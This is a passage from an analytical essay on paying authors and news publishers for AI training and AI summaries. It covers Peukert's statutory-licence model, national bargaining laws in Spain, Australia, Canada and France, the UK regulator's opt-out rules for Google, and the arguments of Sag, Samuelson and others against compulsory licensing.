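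Two groups that favour open access to information also want collective payment. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a well-run licensing market would miss most of the material used in training and would mainly serve the largest developers and owners. The paper builds on a call by the French AI company Mistral for a European content levy. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a levy to finance a general fund for open information, with no individual right to payment. Such a fund could benefit volunteer writers, but a novelist might get nothing from it.

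The "learnright" is often listed with these plans, but it relies on an exclusive right rather than payment set by law. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose a new exclusive right to license AI training, separate from the existing right to control copying. An owner could refuse a licence, and courts would no longer need to decide whether training was fair use. They expect the many sources available to developers to keep prices reasonable. That abundance is a problem for a small site, because a developer that can easily replace it has no reason to pay more than the cent in the earlier example.

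### Peukert's model

*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, makes the fullest economic argument for removing rightsholders' veto. Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, cares more about the supply of new works than about existing ones, and asks which rule would keep enough new work coming at the lowest cost to everyone.

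In his model, what users will pay for an AI service depends on a quantity A:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of it that developers may use. The exponent γ sets how much gaps in coverage hurt. μ is the ratio of the supply of new works to the supply needed to replace those going out of date, capped at 1, and the exponent m sets how much freshness matters. If new work arrives at 80 percent of the replacement rate and m is 0.5, A falls by about 11 percent. A better service attracts more users and is worth more to each, so total benefits rise with the square of A and fall by 20 percent in this example.

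A statutory licence sets σ at 1, because nobody can refuse. AI companies pay a percentage of their revenue, and creators receive what remains after administrative costs. The best rate is the lowest that brings μ back to 1, since anything higher raises prices without making the service better. Peukert used estimates from other research in the model and compared five outcomes, in billions of dollars a year.

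| Rule | Total benefit | Creators' gain after the cost of new work |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | 98.8 | about 0 |
| Negotiated licences, equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 32.2 |
| Free use | 79.8 | 0 |
| Free use unless the owner opts out | 73.9 | 0 |
| Negotiated licences, creators' preferred price | 63.6 | 43.0 |

Peukert stresses that the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. Creators might still oppose the statutory licence he prefers, because in the model it pays them about $2.2 billion, which just covers the cost of the extra work, and leaves them about $32 billion worse off than negotiated licences would. Users are about $42 billion better off under the statutory licence. They also bear most of the cost of royalties through higher prices, so authors' interests in the model conflict more with those of AI's customers than with those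 of AI companies.

He calls the best royalty modest, and it is small compared with the $96.7 billion that users gain. But it leaves AI companies only about $2.3 billion, which implies a rate of around half their revenue. If the industry were larger, a much lower rate could raise the same sum.

The licence works best when fresh content matters, creators respond to money and administration is cheap. If collection costs are high or the AI market is concentrated, the best policy moves towards free use. Peukert therefore wants strong competition policy alongside the licence. But competition also has a drawback in his model, which assumes that AI services have no running costs. As competition approaches perfection, prices and revenue approach zero, so a payment set as a percentage of revenue funds almost no new work. A levy on services that are free to use would have a similar problem.

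Peukert's ranking also omits the Nordic extended licence, which pays authors and lets them opt out. The opt-out regime he simulated scores badly partly because it pays nobody. His results are a reason to avoid unpaid opt-outs, but they don't show that a statutory licence is better than an extended one.

### What governments have done

The European Parliament did not follow the study. Its non-binding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, adopted on March 10, 2026, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, opposes any scheme that gives developers a global training licence for a flat-rate payment. Members said owners must stay free to refuse and to set their own price, and asked the European Commission to help establish voluntary collective agreements in each sector.

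Members asked the Commission to examine immediate payment for past uses where no licensing market yet exists. They also suggested presuming that a collective represents press publishers on AI uses unless a publisher prefers to make its own deals, an arrangement close to an extended licence.

The Commission then consulted on possible measures from September 29 to November 3, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Two weeks later, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that governments were pressing for a new law.

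In November 2024, Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree for an extended licence, which would have let collecting societies license AI training on behalf of non-members. Many writers and artists objected that they would have to opt out of something they had never agreed to, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

India's proposal goes furthest. A government committee published it on December 8, 2025, under the slogan "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* explains that developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. According to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the committee rejected both free text mining, which technology companies wanted, and voluntary licensing, which creators preferred.

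A single body, CRCAT, would collect royalties linked to revenue, including for models already trained, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) adds that developers would owe payment only after launching a commercial product. This addresses Senftleben's concern about charging too early, and means that a laboratory that never sells anything would pay nothing.

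The plan has since stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on October 4 that a second paper, due by February, had not been prepared. Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court gave India's first decision on whether training infringes copyright, in a suit by the news agency ANI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the decision a "narrow escape" for OpenAI.

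The main Western legal systems have no comparable right to payment. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) examines 40 laws, rulings and policy documents issued up to June 2026, mostly from the EU and the United States. It finds that both protect authors through procedures, such as the EU's opt-outs and summaries of training data, rather than through an entitlement to payment.

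### Price, refusal and treaties

The two-cent rate for songs is the standard warning about prices set by politics. Legislators may fix a rate under pressure from whichever industry lobbies harder, then leave it unchanged for decades. An independent board with regular reviews reduces that risk. Peukert advises regulators who are unsure of the best rate to set it slightly high. He argues that a rate slightly above the best one does little harm because it raises prices only a little, while a rate slightly below it cuts the supply of new work and makes the service worse for every user. To follow this advice, regulators would need to know what new work costs and how authors respond to payment, and he concedes that evidence on both is scarce.

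Some authors object to the use itself and would not accept any rate. A poet may not want a machine to learn her style, and a newspaper may not want to supply a competitor. An American appeals court raised this objection in 2001, when the file-sharing service Napster asked to pay royalties instead of being ordered to stop. The court said this would take away the record companies' power to refuse or negotiate. Peukert replies that refusal harms others, because if certain kinds of owner withdraw, the remaining text becomes unrepresentative and so does the AI system trained on it.

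His reply explains why a society might override the poet, but gives her no reason to agree. It is also a weaker argument against one author's refusal than against a mass withdrawal, because a system that can replace any single site loses almost nothing when one leaves. That favours letting authors opt out and paying those who stay. Wolters Kluwer describes another compromise, mandatory collective management, in which authors can exercise a right only through their collecting society, but the society can still refuse a licence.

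International treaties may rule out the broadest plans for AI training. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets countries make exceptions to the right to control copying only in certain special cases, and only if the exception does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. The mechanical and cable licences rely on separate provisions that let countries set conditions for recording songs and for broadcasting, so they don't show that a licence to train on everything would be lawful.

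Wolters Kluwer sees problems with both a narrow and a broad licence. A licence that covered only the copying done in training might pass, since one work earns very little as part of a huge collection. But models sometimes reproduce passages, and a Munich court has held that this can infringe copyright, so developers would still need further permission for their output. A licence that also covered output would let AI products compete with the originals, and would probably fail the second test. Supporters can point to private copying, which affects enormous numbers of works and has survived because the law defines its purpose clearly. Fair payment also helps with the third test, though Wolters Kluwer doubts that any sum makes up for losing the right to refuse.

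### Who should get the money

Payments do not always match actual use, as the studio musicians complained. Scaria (2026) criticizes India's plan in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*, whose title reflects this concern. Peukert answers that nobody can realistically track each work through training, so any system has to divide the money by some other measure.

That answer does not cover retrieval, where payment could be based on the AI company's logs. The choice of measure also determines whether the payment encourages new work, and Peukert's whole case depends on its doing so. Suppose a levy raises $50 million and pays publishers according to their audience. A newspaper with 0.01 percent of the audience receives $5,000, whether it spent the year investigating the water department or rewriting celebrity gossip. Dividing the money by the size of each archive would be worse, since it would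 mainly reward articles that already exist.

A fund could instead pay directly for new reporting, as the musicians' fund paid for new concerts. Someone would then have to choose which newsrooms received grants. Few people minded which musicians were chosen for park concerts, but a newspaper that investigates its city government has good reason to worry if officials appoint the people who decide on its grant.

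## Making platforms bargain with news publishers

A government that doesn't want to set a price or choose which newsrooms deserve grants can give publishers a right to payment and leave the amount to negotiation. Germany, Spain, Australia and Canada have each tried a version of this with Google or with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. But the right is worth little to a publisher that depends too heavily on a platform to leave it.

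Suppose Google sends the newspaper with the lead story 100,000 readers a month. At 50 cents each, as in the earlier example, they are worth $50,000 to the paper. If the paper vanished from the search results, Google might lose only $1,000, because nearly everyone would click on something else. An agreement is therefore worth $51,000 a month to the two sides together. Equally skilled bargainers would split that gain evenly, and for each to end up $25,500 better off, the newspaper would have to pay Google $24,500. A free listing is a better deal for the paper than that, so it will waive its fee if it is allowed to.

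Supporters of bargaining laws argue that this split reflects Google's dominance, which leaves the paper with no alternative, rather than the value of the reporting. Google handles more than 90 percent of general searches in Britain, according to Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out*. If hundreds of papers left together, users would notice the gaps and Google would lose far more than $1,000 per paper, but competition law normally forbids publishers from organizing a boycott. Supporters conclude that the state has to change what each side loses when talks fail.

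### Germany and Spain

Germany's 2013 law gave press publishers a one-year exclusive right over commercial use of their articles by search engines and similar services. Links, single words and very short excerpts stayed free, though the law didn't define "very short". VG Media, a collective whose members included Axel Springer, the publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, asked Google for a share of its revenue.

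In October 2014 Google replied that it would list VG Media's members by headline only, without the usual excerpt and thumbnail, unless they let it use these for free. The members agreed, except that Axel Springer held out for four of its sites. After two weeks it reported that visits from Google's search results had fallen by nearly 40 percent and visits from Google News by nearly 80 percent, and it granted the free licence for those sites too. Google paid nothing, while several smaller search services, which had no free licence, had already dropped VG Media's members to avoid paying, so the law gave Google an advantage over its rivals. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that Germany couldn't enforce the law because the government had never notified the European Commission of the draft.

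Spanish legislators tried to stop publishers from giving up payment in that way. Their 2014 law let aggregators, services that collect headlines and excerpts from many news sites, show short excerpts without permission. Aggregators had to pay compensation through a collecting society, and publishers could not waive it. Google News carried no advertising in Spain, so Google had little to lose by leaving. Google closed the Spanish edition in December 2014, two weeks before the law took effect, and removed Spanish publishers from the other editions, but kept its ordinary search engine running.

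Publishers received nothing from Google News, and those willing to appear there for free could not choose to do so. The newspaper association that had lobbied for the fee asked the authorities to intervene. Google News returned only in 2022, after Spain changed the law to let publishers negotiate for themselves.

### What the closure cost publishers

An aggregator can take readers from publishers if people read only the headline and excerpt. It can also send readers to articles they would not otherwise have found. The Spanish closure let economists measure which effect was larger.

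Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, compared Google News users with a synthetic control group, a combination of other readers chosen to resemble them. They used data from more than 100,000 people in Spain who browsed with Microsoft products and had agreed to share their records, according to Copyright Evidence's *Athey, Mobius and Pal (2017)*. After Google News closed in Spain, its former users read about 20 percent less news overall and viewed 10 percent fewer pages on publishers' own sites.

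Small publishers bore most of that loss, and Athey and colleagues found no significant change in the overall traffic of large ones. People who had lost Google News could still go straight to a newspaper they knew, but they read less breaking news and hard news. They also read less on topics their favourite papers covered poorly, where a small local site would have been useful.

In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil reached a similar result with a different method, difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places an event didn't affect from the change in the place it did. Their data covered 151 news sites, 50 of them Spanish and the others German, French and Italian. Daily visits to Spanish outlets fell by 8 to 14 percent, with larger losses at smaller outlets. Calzada and Gil also estimated that the German dispute reduced visits to Axel Springer's sites by about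 8 percent. Their figure is lower than the company's own because it counts all visits, not only those from Google.

The two studies are good evidence that Google News sent publishers more readers than it took, and that a fee nobody could waive hurt the outlets least able to absorb the loss. *A Google tax may be a bad idea after all*, a summary from the Smith School of Business, quotes the researchers as favouring a policy that lets publishers and aggregators negotiate their own terms. But Google News mostly showed headlines and links, whereas a chatbot's answer gives the reader the substance of the article and is more likely to replace a visit to the publisher's site. The Spanish figures therefore can't show how many visits publishers lose to AI summaries.

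### Australia puts a price on refusing

Australia's 2021 code worked mainly as a threat, although Reuters' *Australian parliament passes news media bargaining code* (2021) describes it as making payment compulsory. The Treasurer could designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with registered news businesses. If talks failed, each side would submit one final offer, and an arbitrator would have to choose one of the two rather than set a figure in between. This rule discourages extreme offers. If the arbitrator thinks A$300,000 is fair, a platform that offers A$50,000 will lose to a publisher that asks for A$500,000, because the publisher's figure is closer.

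Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Facebook blocked news there for about a week in February 2021, and the block also removed the pages of health departments and charities. The government then agreed that the Treasurer would take existing deals into account before designating a platform, and both companies signed agreements with large publishers. The deals delivered about A$250 million, according to *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*, a statement by opposition senator Sarah Henderson. No Treasurer ever designated a platform, so no case went to arbitration. Facebook was free to turn down the public broadcaster SBS and the academic news site The Conversation, both of which had deals with Google.

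Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its agreements, although Google renewed many of its own. The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* quotes Meta's explanation: "People don't come to Facebook for news and political content". Designating Meta would have achieved little, because the code applied only to platforms that carried news and Meta could remove news from its platforms.

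In August 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge that applies whether or not a platform carries news, so platforms can no longer avoid paying by dropping it (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). Companies with large social media or search services and more than A$250 million in Australian digital advertising revenue owe 2.75 percent of that revenue. A platform can reduce the charge by paying at least eight separate news groups for their work, according to the law firm JWS's guide, *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026). Each dollar paid to a large publisher reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar paid to a small or medium one reduces it by A$2.

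A platform with A$2 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$55 million. It could cancel that charge by signing deals worth A$36.7 million with large publishers, or A$27.5 million with small ones, provided that no single deal made up more than a quarter of the offset. Under the 2021 code, a platform that dropped news saved the cost of its deals, but now this platform would pay at least A$18 million more than the deals would have cost.

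The government will distribute the money it collects largely according to how many editorial workers each outlet employs, with extra weight for small, regional and minority-serving outlets. Presenters and sports commentators don't count. Ten percent may go to grants, including for the Australian Associated Press newswire. A newspaper would therefore get more of the money by hiring another investigative reporter than by attracting more readers to celebrity gossip. Officials would still decide which jobs count, but they would not have to judge which investigations deserve money.

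ChannelNews' *Australia passes new law to make tech giants pay for news* reports government estimates that the law would yield A$200 million to A$250 million a year if platforms make deals, and A$350 million to A$400 million if they pay the charge instead. Publishers as a group would receive more if the platforms refused to deal, though large publishers may still do better with their own agreements.

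Small outlets have reason to worry about how the money is shared. A University of Technology Sydney commentary, UTS (2026), criticized an earlier draft that could have sent all the platforms' money to four recipients, and objected that large firms with deals would be near the front of the queue for the remaining money. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that the government cut the cap on any outlet's share of a platform's levy payment from 25 percent to 17 percent, then restored it to 25 percent a week later after Nine and News Corp complained.

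The scheme excludes any search service that relies solely or primarily on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, but includes one that merely uses them to summarize results. ChatGPT is therefore exempt, while Google's search engine is covered even when it puts an AI summary at the top of the page. If Australians start taking their news questions to ChatGPT instead of Google, the advertising revenue that supports the charge may shrink.

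### Canada's law and Meta's block

Canada modelled its Online News Act of 2023 on the Australian code, with final-offer arbitration as the last resort. The act covered dominant platforms that made news available, even if only by linking to it. The government expected Google to pay about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million.

Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023, before the Online News Act took effect, and has blocked it ever since. Google obtained an exemption by agreeing to pay C$100 million a year until 2029 to the Canadian Journalism Collective, an independent body that divides the money among news organizations. Publishers therefore receive less than half of what the government had forecast, and some already had separate deals with Google before the act.

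The two companies responded differently because they needed news to different degrees. People use a search engine to find out what has just happened, and one that couldn't tell them would look broken. Facebook's users mostly come to see their friends and groups, and they stay when the articles disappear. In Spain, Google had acted as Meta did, because it could close a separate news product without damaging its search engine.

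The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, tracked the Facebook pages of almost a thousand Canadian news outlets before and after the block. Over the first few months, engagement (likes, comments and shares) fell by about 64 percent for national outlets and 85 percent for local ones, and almost half the local outlets stopped posting on Facebook. Engagement did not fall to zero partly because the pages still had some readers abroad. A year after the block began, about 30 percent of local outlets were not active on any social media. People kept discussing politics in Facebook groups at about the same rate, often by posting screenshots of articles.

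These figures measure engagement, not visits or income, so they can't be compared with the Spanish ones. As in Spain, though, the outlets with the smallest audiences of their own suffered most. Under such a block, the newspaper that uncovered the lead in the water could not have posted its story where many residents would look for it. Residents of Yellowknife couldn't find news stories there when wildfires forced them to evacuate weeks after the block began.

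Meta may still restore news on its own terms. *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (The Canadian Press, 2026) cites a Politico report that Meta had offered to restore news, seek commercial deals with publishers and fund two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective in exchange for an exemption. The proposal was part of trade negotiations with the United States, which broke down in August 2026. In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a December letter to the culture minister, the union Unifor objected to exempting Meta.

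In *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, the blogger howardalaw (2026) argues that the rumoured deal would restore the situation before the act. Meta would pay nothing for links, and it would choose which outlets to pay for material used in its AI products and mostly dictate the prices. He calls the act "born middle-aged" because it concerns links while Google is rebuilding its search engine around AI answers. A parliamentary committee has recommended that the government uphold the act and consider updating it for AI.

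### The EU right and the French fines

The EU extended a press publishers' right to all its members in 2019. The right lasts two years and covers commercial services' online use of articles, again with exceptions for links and very short extracts. It also entitles journalists to a share of the income. France was the first member to apply it. As it had in Germany, Google refused to show excerpts from publishers that didn't grant a free licence, and most French publishers granted one.

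The outcome changed when the French competition authority treated Google's conduct as a probable abuse of its dominant position. In 2020 it ordered Google to negotiate in good faith and forbade it to let the talks affect how it displayed or ranked publishers' articles. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had agreed to pay a group of 121 French publications $76 million over three years. The authority fined Google €500 million that year for disobeying the order, and in 2022 it accepted Google's binding commitments.

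In March 2024 France's competition authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking its commitments. Google had used publishers' articles to train Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, without telling the publishers or the authority. Until September 2023, publishers also had no technical way to refuse that use without affecting how their articles appeared in Google's search and news services. The authority found that this had made it harder for them to negotiate a price. It did not decide whether the press publishers' right covers AI training.

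German publishers have the same EU right, but no comparable order backs it. Corint Media, the successor to VG Media, asked Google for €420 million for 2022 and later accepted an interim payment of €3.2 million a year. Some of the difference reflects Corint's high opening demand, but French publishers also had a regulator that could punish Google for stalling, while German publishers mainly had the prospect of a long arbitration.

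### Refusing AI summaries without leaving search

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its ordinary results, put publishers in the same kind of bind, because a publisher that kept its articles out of the summaries risked losing its place in search. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) responded by imposing binding rules on Google, which it had already designated as having entrenched market power in search.

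The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from generative AI, inside and outside its search engine. The opt-out covers training, including fine-tuning, and the use of pages to ground answers. Google may not rank publishers lower in ordinary search results for opting out. It must also credit sources clearly, with links, and give publishers figures on how people interact with their material in AI features. The CMA says Google has nine months to comply.

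Google objected that publishers could free-ride by opting into grounding to keep their traffic while opting out of the training that makes AI products possible. The CMA did not require separate controls for grounding and training outside search. It did require that publishers be able to opt out page by page, despite Google's argument that this would mean costly repeated crawling.

The opt-out doesn't require Google to remove articles that its models have already been trained on. Google may also still use copies in open-source datasets, though many publishers wanted the CMA to forbid this. The rules apply only to Google, and one respondent complained that Google would need publishers' consent while other AI developers faced only ordinary copyright law.

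The larger problem is that few publishers may dare to opt out. Suppose ten papers cover a rise in local taxes and 100,000 people search for the news. Without an AI summary, each paper gets 10,000 visits. With one, only 20,000 people click a link, half of them in the summary and half in the results below it, so each paper gets 2,000 visits. A paper that opts out alone loses its 1,000 visits from the summary, which Google can still write from the other nine. If all ten opted out, Google would have nothing to summarize and each paper would get its 10,000 visits back.

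Publishers made a version of this argument to the CMA and asked for rules on payment. Two respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, proposed mandatory licensing, arguing that unequal bargaining power had undermined the EU right. The CMA replied that the opt-out would improve publishers' bargaining position, and that the regulator would bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed. In January, the CMA had envisaged waiting 12 months before deciding on fair terms (*Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026).

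Google says it is testing the controls with some British sites before offering them worldwide. In 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' material in AI summaries. Rijo (2026) reports in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* that publishers were still pressing for action in October 2026. In a newer dispute, publishers' joint opposition to Meta's new terms on the use of their content won a month's delay, according to Guaglione (2026) in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*. The head of Britain's News Media Association said Meta was holding publishers "over a barrel", according to Brooker (2026) in *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief*. The association wants the government to back the CMA in regulating Meta.

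### When the source is replaceable

Users are less likely to notice when an AI service drops a source than when a search engine does. Someone who searches for a newspaper by name will notice if it is missing, but an AI answer written from other pages gives no sign that the newspaper was left out.

Suppose a law charges AI services two cents each time an answer uses a registered publisher's article. A service that uses a newspaper's article about lead in the local water to answer 50,000 residents would owe the newspaper $1,000. But the service could use a rival site's free rewrite instead, and the newspaper would lose both the fee and the link. Spain's law had this flaw because platforms owed money only if they used the news.

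A company owes a charge like Australia's whether or not it carries news, which removes the reward for dropping news altogether. The company can still drop a particular publisher, because eight suitable deals can cancel the whole charge and that publisher may not be among the eight. There would then be no money to distribute. Extending the charge to chatbots would also require a base other than advertising revenue, since a company that sells subscriptions may have little of it.

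A second British requirement, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), obliges Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. This protects publishers that ask for payment from being removed from results in retaliation, but it does not require Google to buy their content.

The newspaper has the most leverage over a story that nobody else has. With page-by-page control, it could withhold the water investigation from AI answers but leave in its weather forecasts and match reports. It would then lose little by refusing, and the service would have no other source for the story. That leverage lasts only until another site publishes a rewrite that AI services can use, and neither copyright nor the hot news doctrine reliably prevents this.

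## The case against requiring payment for training

A newspaper has some bargaining power with an AI service when it has just broken a story, but almost none with a company training a model. Opponents of compulsory payment build on this difference, arguing that payments for training could never reach most of the people whose writing the models use, and that requiring them would protect the richest AI companies from new competitors.

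In "Fair Learning", published in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey contended that training on copyrighted work should generally be fair use. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, reports two of their reasons. Asking permission for so much material is impractical, and developers who had to ask would train on whatever they could get cheaply, which would bias their systems.

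### What one article is worth

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 1,000-word newspaper story is about 1,300 tokens, or one part in 11 billion of the total. If Meta had divided $1 billion among its text sources by length, the newspaper would have received about 9 cents for the story. Paying an employee $20 an hour to spend half an hour agreeing on the price would have cost about a hundred times as much.

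Sag concludes that developers will negotiate only with companies that control large collections. OpenAI was able to put a price on the combined archives of Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue, Wired and The New Yorker, and negotiate once instead of with tens of thousands of individual writers. Few such companies exist, and the big technology firms already own some of them.

Supporters of a statutory licence accept the 9-cent figure but reject the conclusion, because they would charge for the collection as a whole. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, doubts that licensing can work but accepts the fairness argument for payment. In *Generative AI* (2025), a lecture to a conference on copyright politics, she said the plaintiffs "have a point", because developers expect enormous profits from systems built on authors' works and have generally paid the authors nothing.

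### Too few owners, with too little text

Sag also argues that the owners worth negotiating with don't have enough text. He and the law professor Peter Yu calculated that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write as much text as the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. That implies 47.5 million tokens a year, or 130,000 a day, which is close to 100 articles of 1,000 words. That rate is plausible for a newspaper of its size, and even at three times the rate the Times would need more than 100,000 years. If it had published at the assumed rate since its founding in 1851, its archive would hold about 8 billion tokens, or 0.06 percent of the total.

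A single newspaper is a weak test, though, since nobody proposes to train a model on the Times alone. Books would supply more text, but the 7 million or so pirated books that Anthropic downloaded, at 100,000 words each, would come to only some 930 billion tokens, or 6 percent of Llama 3's training data. Sag's point about volume still holds, and he adds that professional publishers couldn't supply the variety that a general model needs either.

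Matthew Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, thinks the test should instead be whether developers could license professional work, leaving aside blog posts, forum threads and customer reviews (*Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, 2025). The association has about 110 members, and a licence from one publisher might cover more than 100,000 books. Fifteen news groups, including Gannett, Hearst and News Corp, account for between 10 and 13 percent of the addresses in three collections of web pages that developers have used or copied. That count comes from Ziff Davis, which is one of the fifteen and is suing OpenAI. Reddit users' recommendations determined which pages went into the collections, so the share of news in them is probably higher than on the web as a whole.

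These figures are consistent with Sag's, since fifteen contracts would leave about nine-tenths of a carefully chosen collection unlicensed. But they show that a developer could have licensed a valuable part of its material with a modest legal team. Copyhype reports that Meta started seeking licences, then gave up after learning that most of the works it wanted were on the pirate site LibGen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called licensing a "legal/practice/business slog", which implies that it was tedious but possible.

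Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable", meaning that a model works equally well with or without any particular item. Stratton also argues that, if so, a developer loses nothing when one publisher refuses to sell. This answers the complaint that a single owner could block a model. It doesn't help a developer who needs permission from everyone who ever posted a comment, because most of them will never answer, and a strict permission rule treats silence as refusal.

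The dispute is therefore about whether the law can treat the two kinds of writing differently. Regan Smith is general counsel of the News/Media Alliance, which represents professional publishers. In *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* (2025), she considers it unprecedented to let difficulties with other people's content override those publishers' rights. Copyright gives a Reddit comment the same protection as a novel, but fair use could distinguish them indirectly. A judge who followed Newman's reasoning in *Texaco* would find some harm to a publisher that sells training licences and none to the commenter. Sag's arithmetic doesn't rule this out, and he concedes that the impossibility of licensing everything doesn't settle whether training is fair use.

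### Why a collective might not help

Sag predicts that a collective like ASCAP, the obvious remedy for a market with too many small owners, would fail for language models. He thinks that without a record of which works shaped an answer, the collective would have to divide its money equally among everyone with a claim, including anyone whose social media posts ended up in the training data.

If the collective raised $1 billion a year and had 500 million claimants, each would be due $2. If checking a claim and sending the money cost $5, the collective would spend $2.5 billion to distribute $1 billion. Sag expects the collective to pay only the large owners that already have their own deals, and compares it to a tax or the old trade in indulgences.

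Samuelson (2026), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examined payment for training, including versions in which the law would require it or impose a levy. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the issue's articles on law and AI, reports that she found prohibitive transaction costs. Large publishers may be able to negotiate training licences, but collective licensing for individual authors is infeasible without some intervention.

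Her 2025 lecture lists the practical obstacles. Much of what is on the internet has no known owner. A publisher and an author may disagree about which of them holds the training rights, which neither had in mind when they signed their contract. Collectives such as the Copyright Clearance Center probably lack the rights to license at the necessary scale. They also don't hold the works themselves, so developers, who want files as well as permission, go to publishers.

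Samuelson points to American precedents that went badly. In 2008 Google agreed to settle the lawsuits over its book scanning by paying $60 a book and giving 63 percent of its income from the scans to a registry for copyright owners. Owners would have been included unless they opted out. A court rejected the settlement, and Google later won on fair use without paying. In 1992 Congress put a levy on digital audio recorders, but the computer industry had lobbied to exclude hard drives. People copied music on computers and MP3 players instead, and the levy raised little. Samuelson doubts that Congress would now pass a compulsory licence for AI, even if someone designed a good one.

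The payments would be $2 only if a collective had to pay everybody. If it paid only the 2 million people and companies who had published books, journalism or other professional work and registered a claim, each would receive an average of $500, and administration would cost $10 million instead of $2.5 billion. Malone and Pasquale take this approach in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright*. They expect creators who want payment to opt in, so nobody would have to track down the rest. ASCAP also began by paying only some songwriters.

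Such a scheme would be unfair to the forum user whose explanation of a plumbing problem contributed more to a model than a forgettable novel did, but it would still be fairer to the novelist than paying nobody. In *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, Stephens replies to an earlier version of Samuelson's objections and thinks collectives will eventually overcome them. He mentions a suggestion in a U.S. Copyright Office report that a work's existing revenue could roughly indicate its share. However, Wolters Kluwer cites a 2025 questionnaire in which EU member states reported that collective licences for AI training were still rare.

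*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to compare unrestricted fair use with strong property rights, and finds that neither combines technological progress with incentives to produce good work.

### Who could afford to pay

Payment might also reduce competition among AI companies, an argument that Lemley has developed with Jacob Noti-Victor, another law professor. They ask why OpenAI and Amazon pay for material that the companies say they may use for free, and why the companies pay publishers that haven't sued them. They attribute these payments to a strategy they call anticompetitive acquiescence.

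Each licensing deal helps create a market that can count against a fair use defence, so courts may eventually decide that all developers must pay. OpenAI, Google and Meta trained their early models without paying and can afford the fees now. A startup would have to pay before it had earned anything, or go to court with a weaker defence than its older rivals had. Lemley and Noti-Victor see a precedent in music streaming, where the established services accepted an arguably duplicate royalty for nearly a decade before Congress easily made it compulsory. They want judges to discount licensing deals when deciding whether training is fair.

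Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases, and both companies would benefit if judges took that advice. The theory also depends on big AI companies damaging their own defence in dozens of lawsuits to hurt competitors. Lemley and Noti-Victor admit that the companies may simply want certainty and that the harm to rivals may be a side effect.

Shishene Jing, who investigated the AI industry for the Federal Trade Commission, accepts their logic but disputes their prediction. A precedent hurts a startup only if someone sues the startup. Jing (2026) points out in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* that a training lawsuit costs about the same whether the defendant is a giant or a firm of four people, and the small firm would go bankrupt before it paid. Plaintiffs have almost always sued rich companies. Patent owners who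 make no products do the same, and are about twice as likely to sue a company that has much more cash than its peers.

Jing's evidence is convincing for little-known firms but less reassuring for successful startups, which are more worth suing, as investors know. Some owners also sue small firms that compete with them, as Thomson Reuters did with Ross. Jing concedes that collectives could change her conclusion, because an organization that sends standard claims cheaply might find small firms worth pursuing. She worries more about exclusive licences, which would lock competitors out of a collection whatever courts decide about fair use.

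The competition argument is stronger against private deals than against payment itself. Christian Peukert, whose economic model favours a statutory licence, also worries about concentration. In *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (ProMarket, 2025), he argues that the same terms should be open to every AI company. India's plan would address this concern by charging developers nothing until they launch a commercial product.

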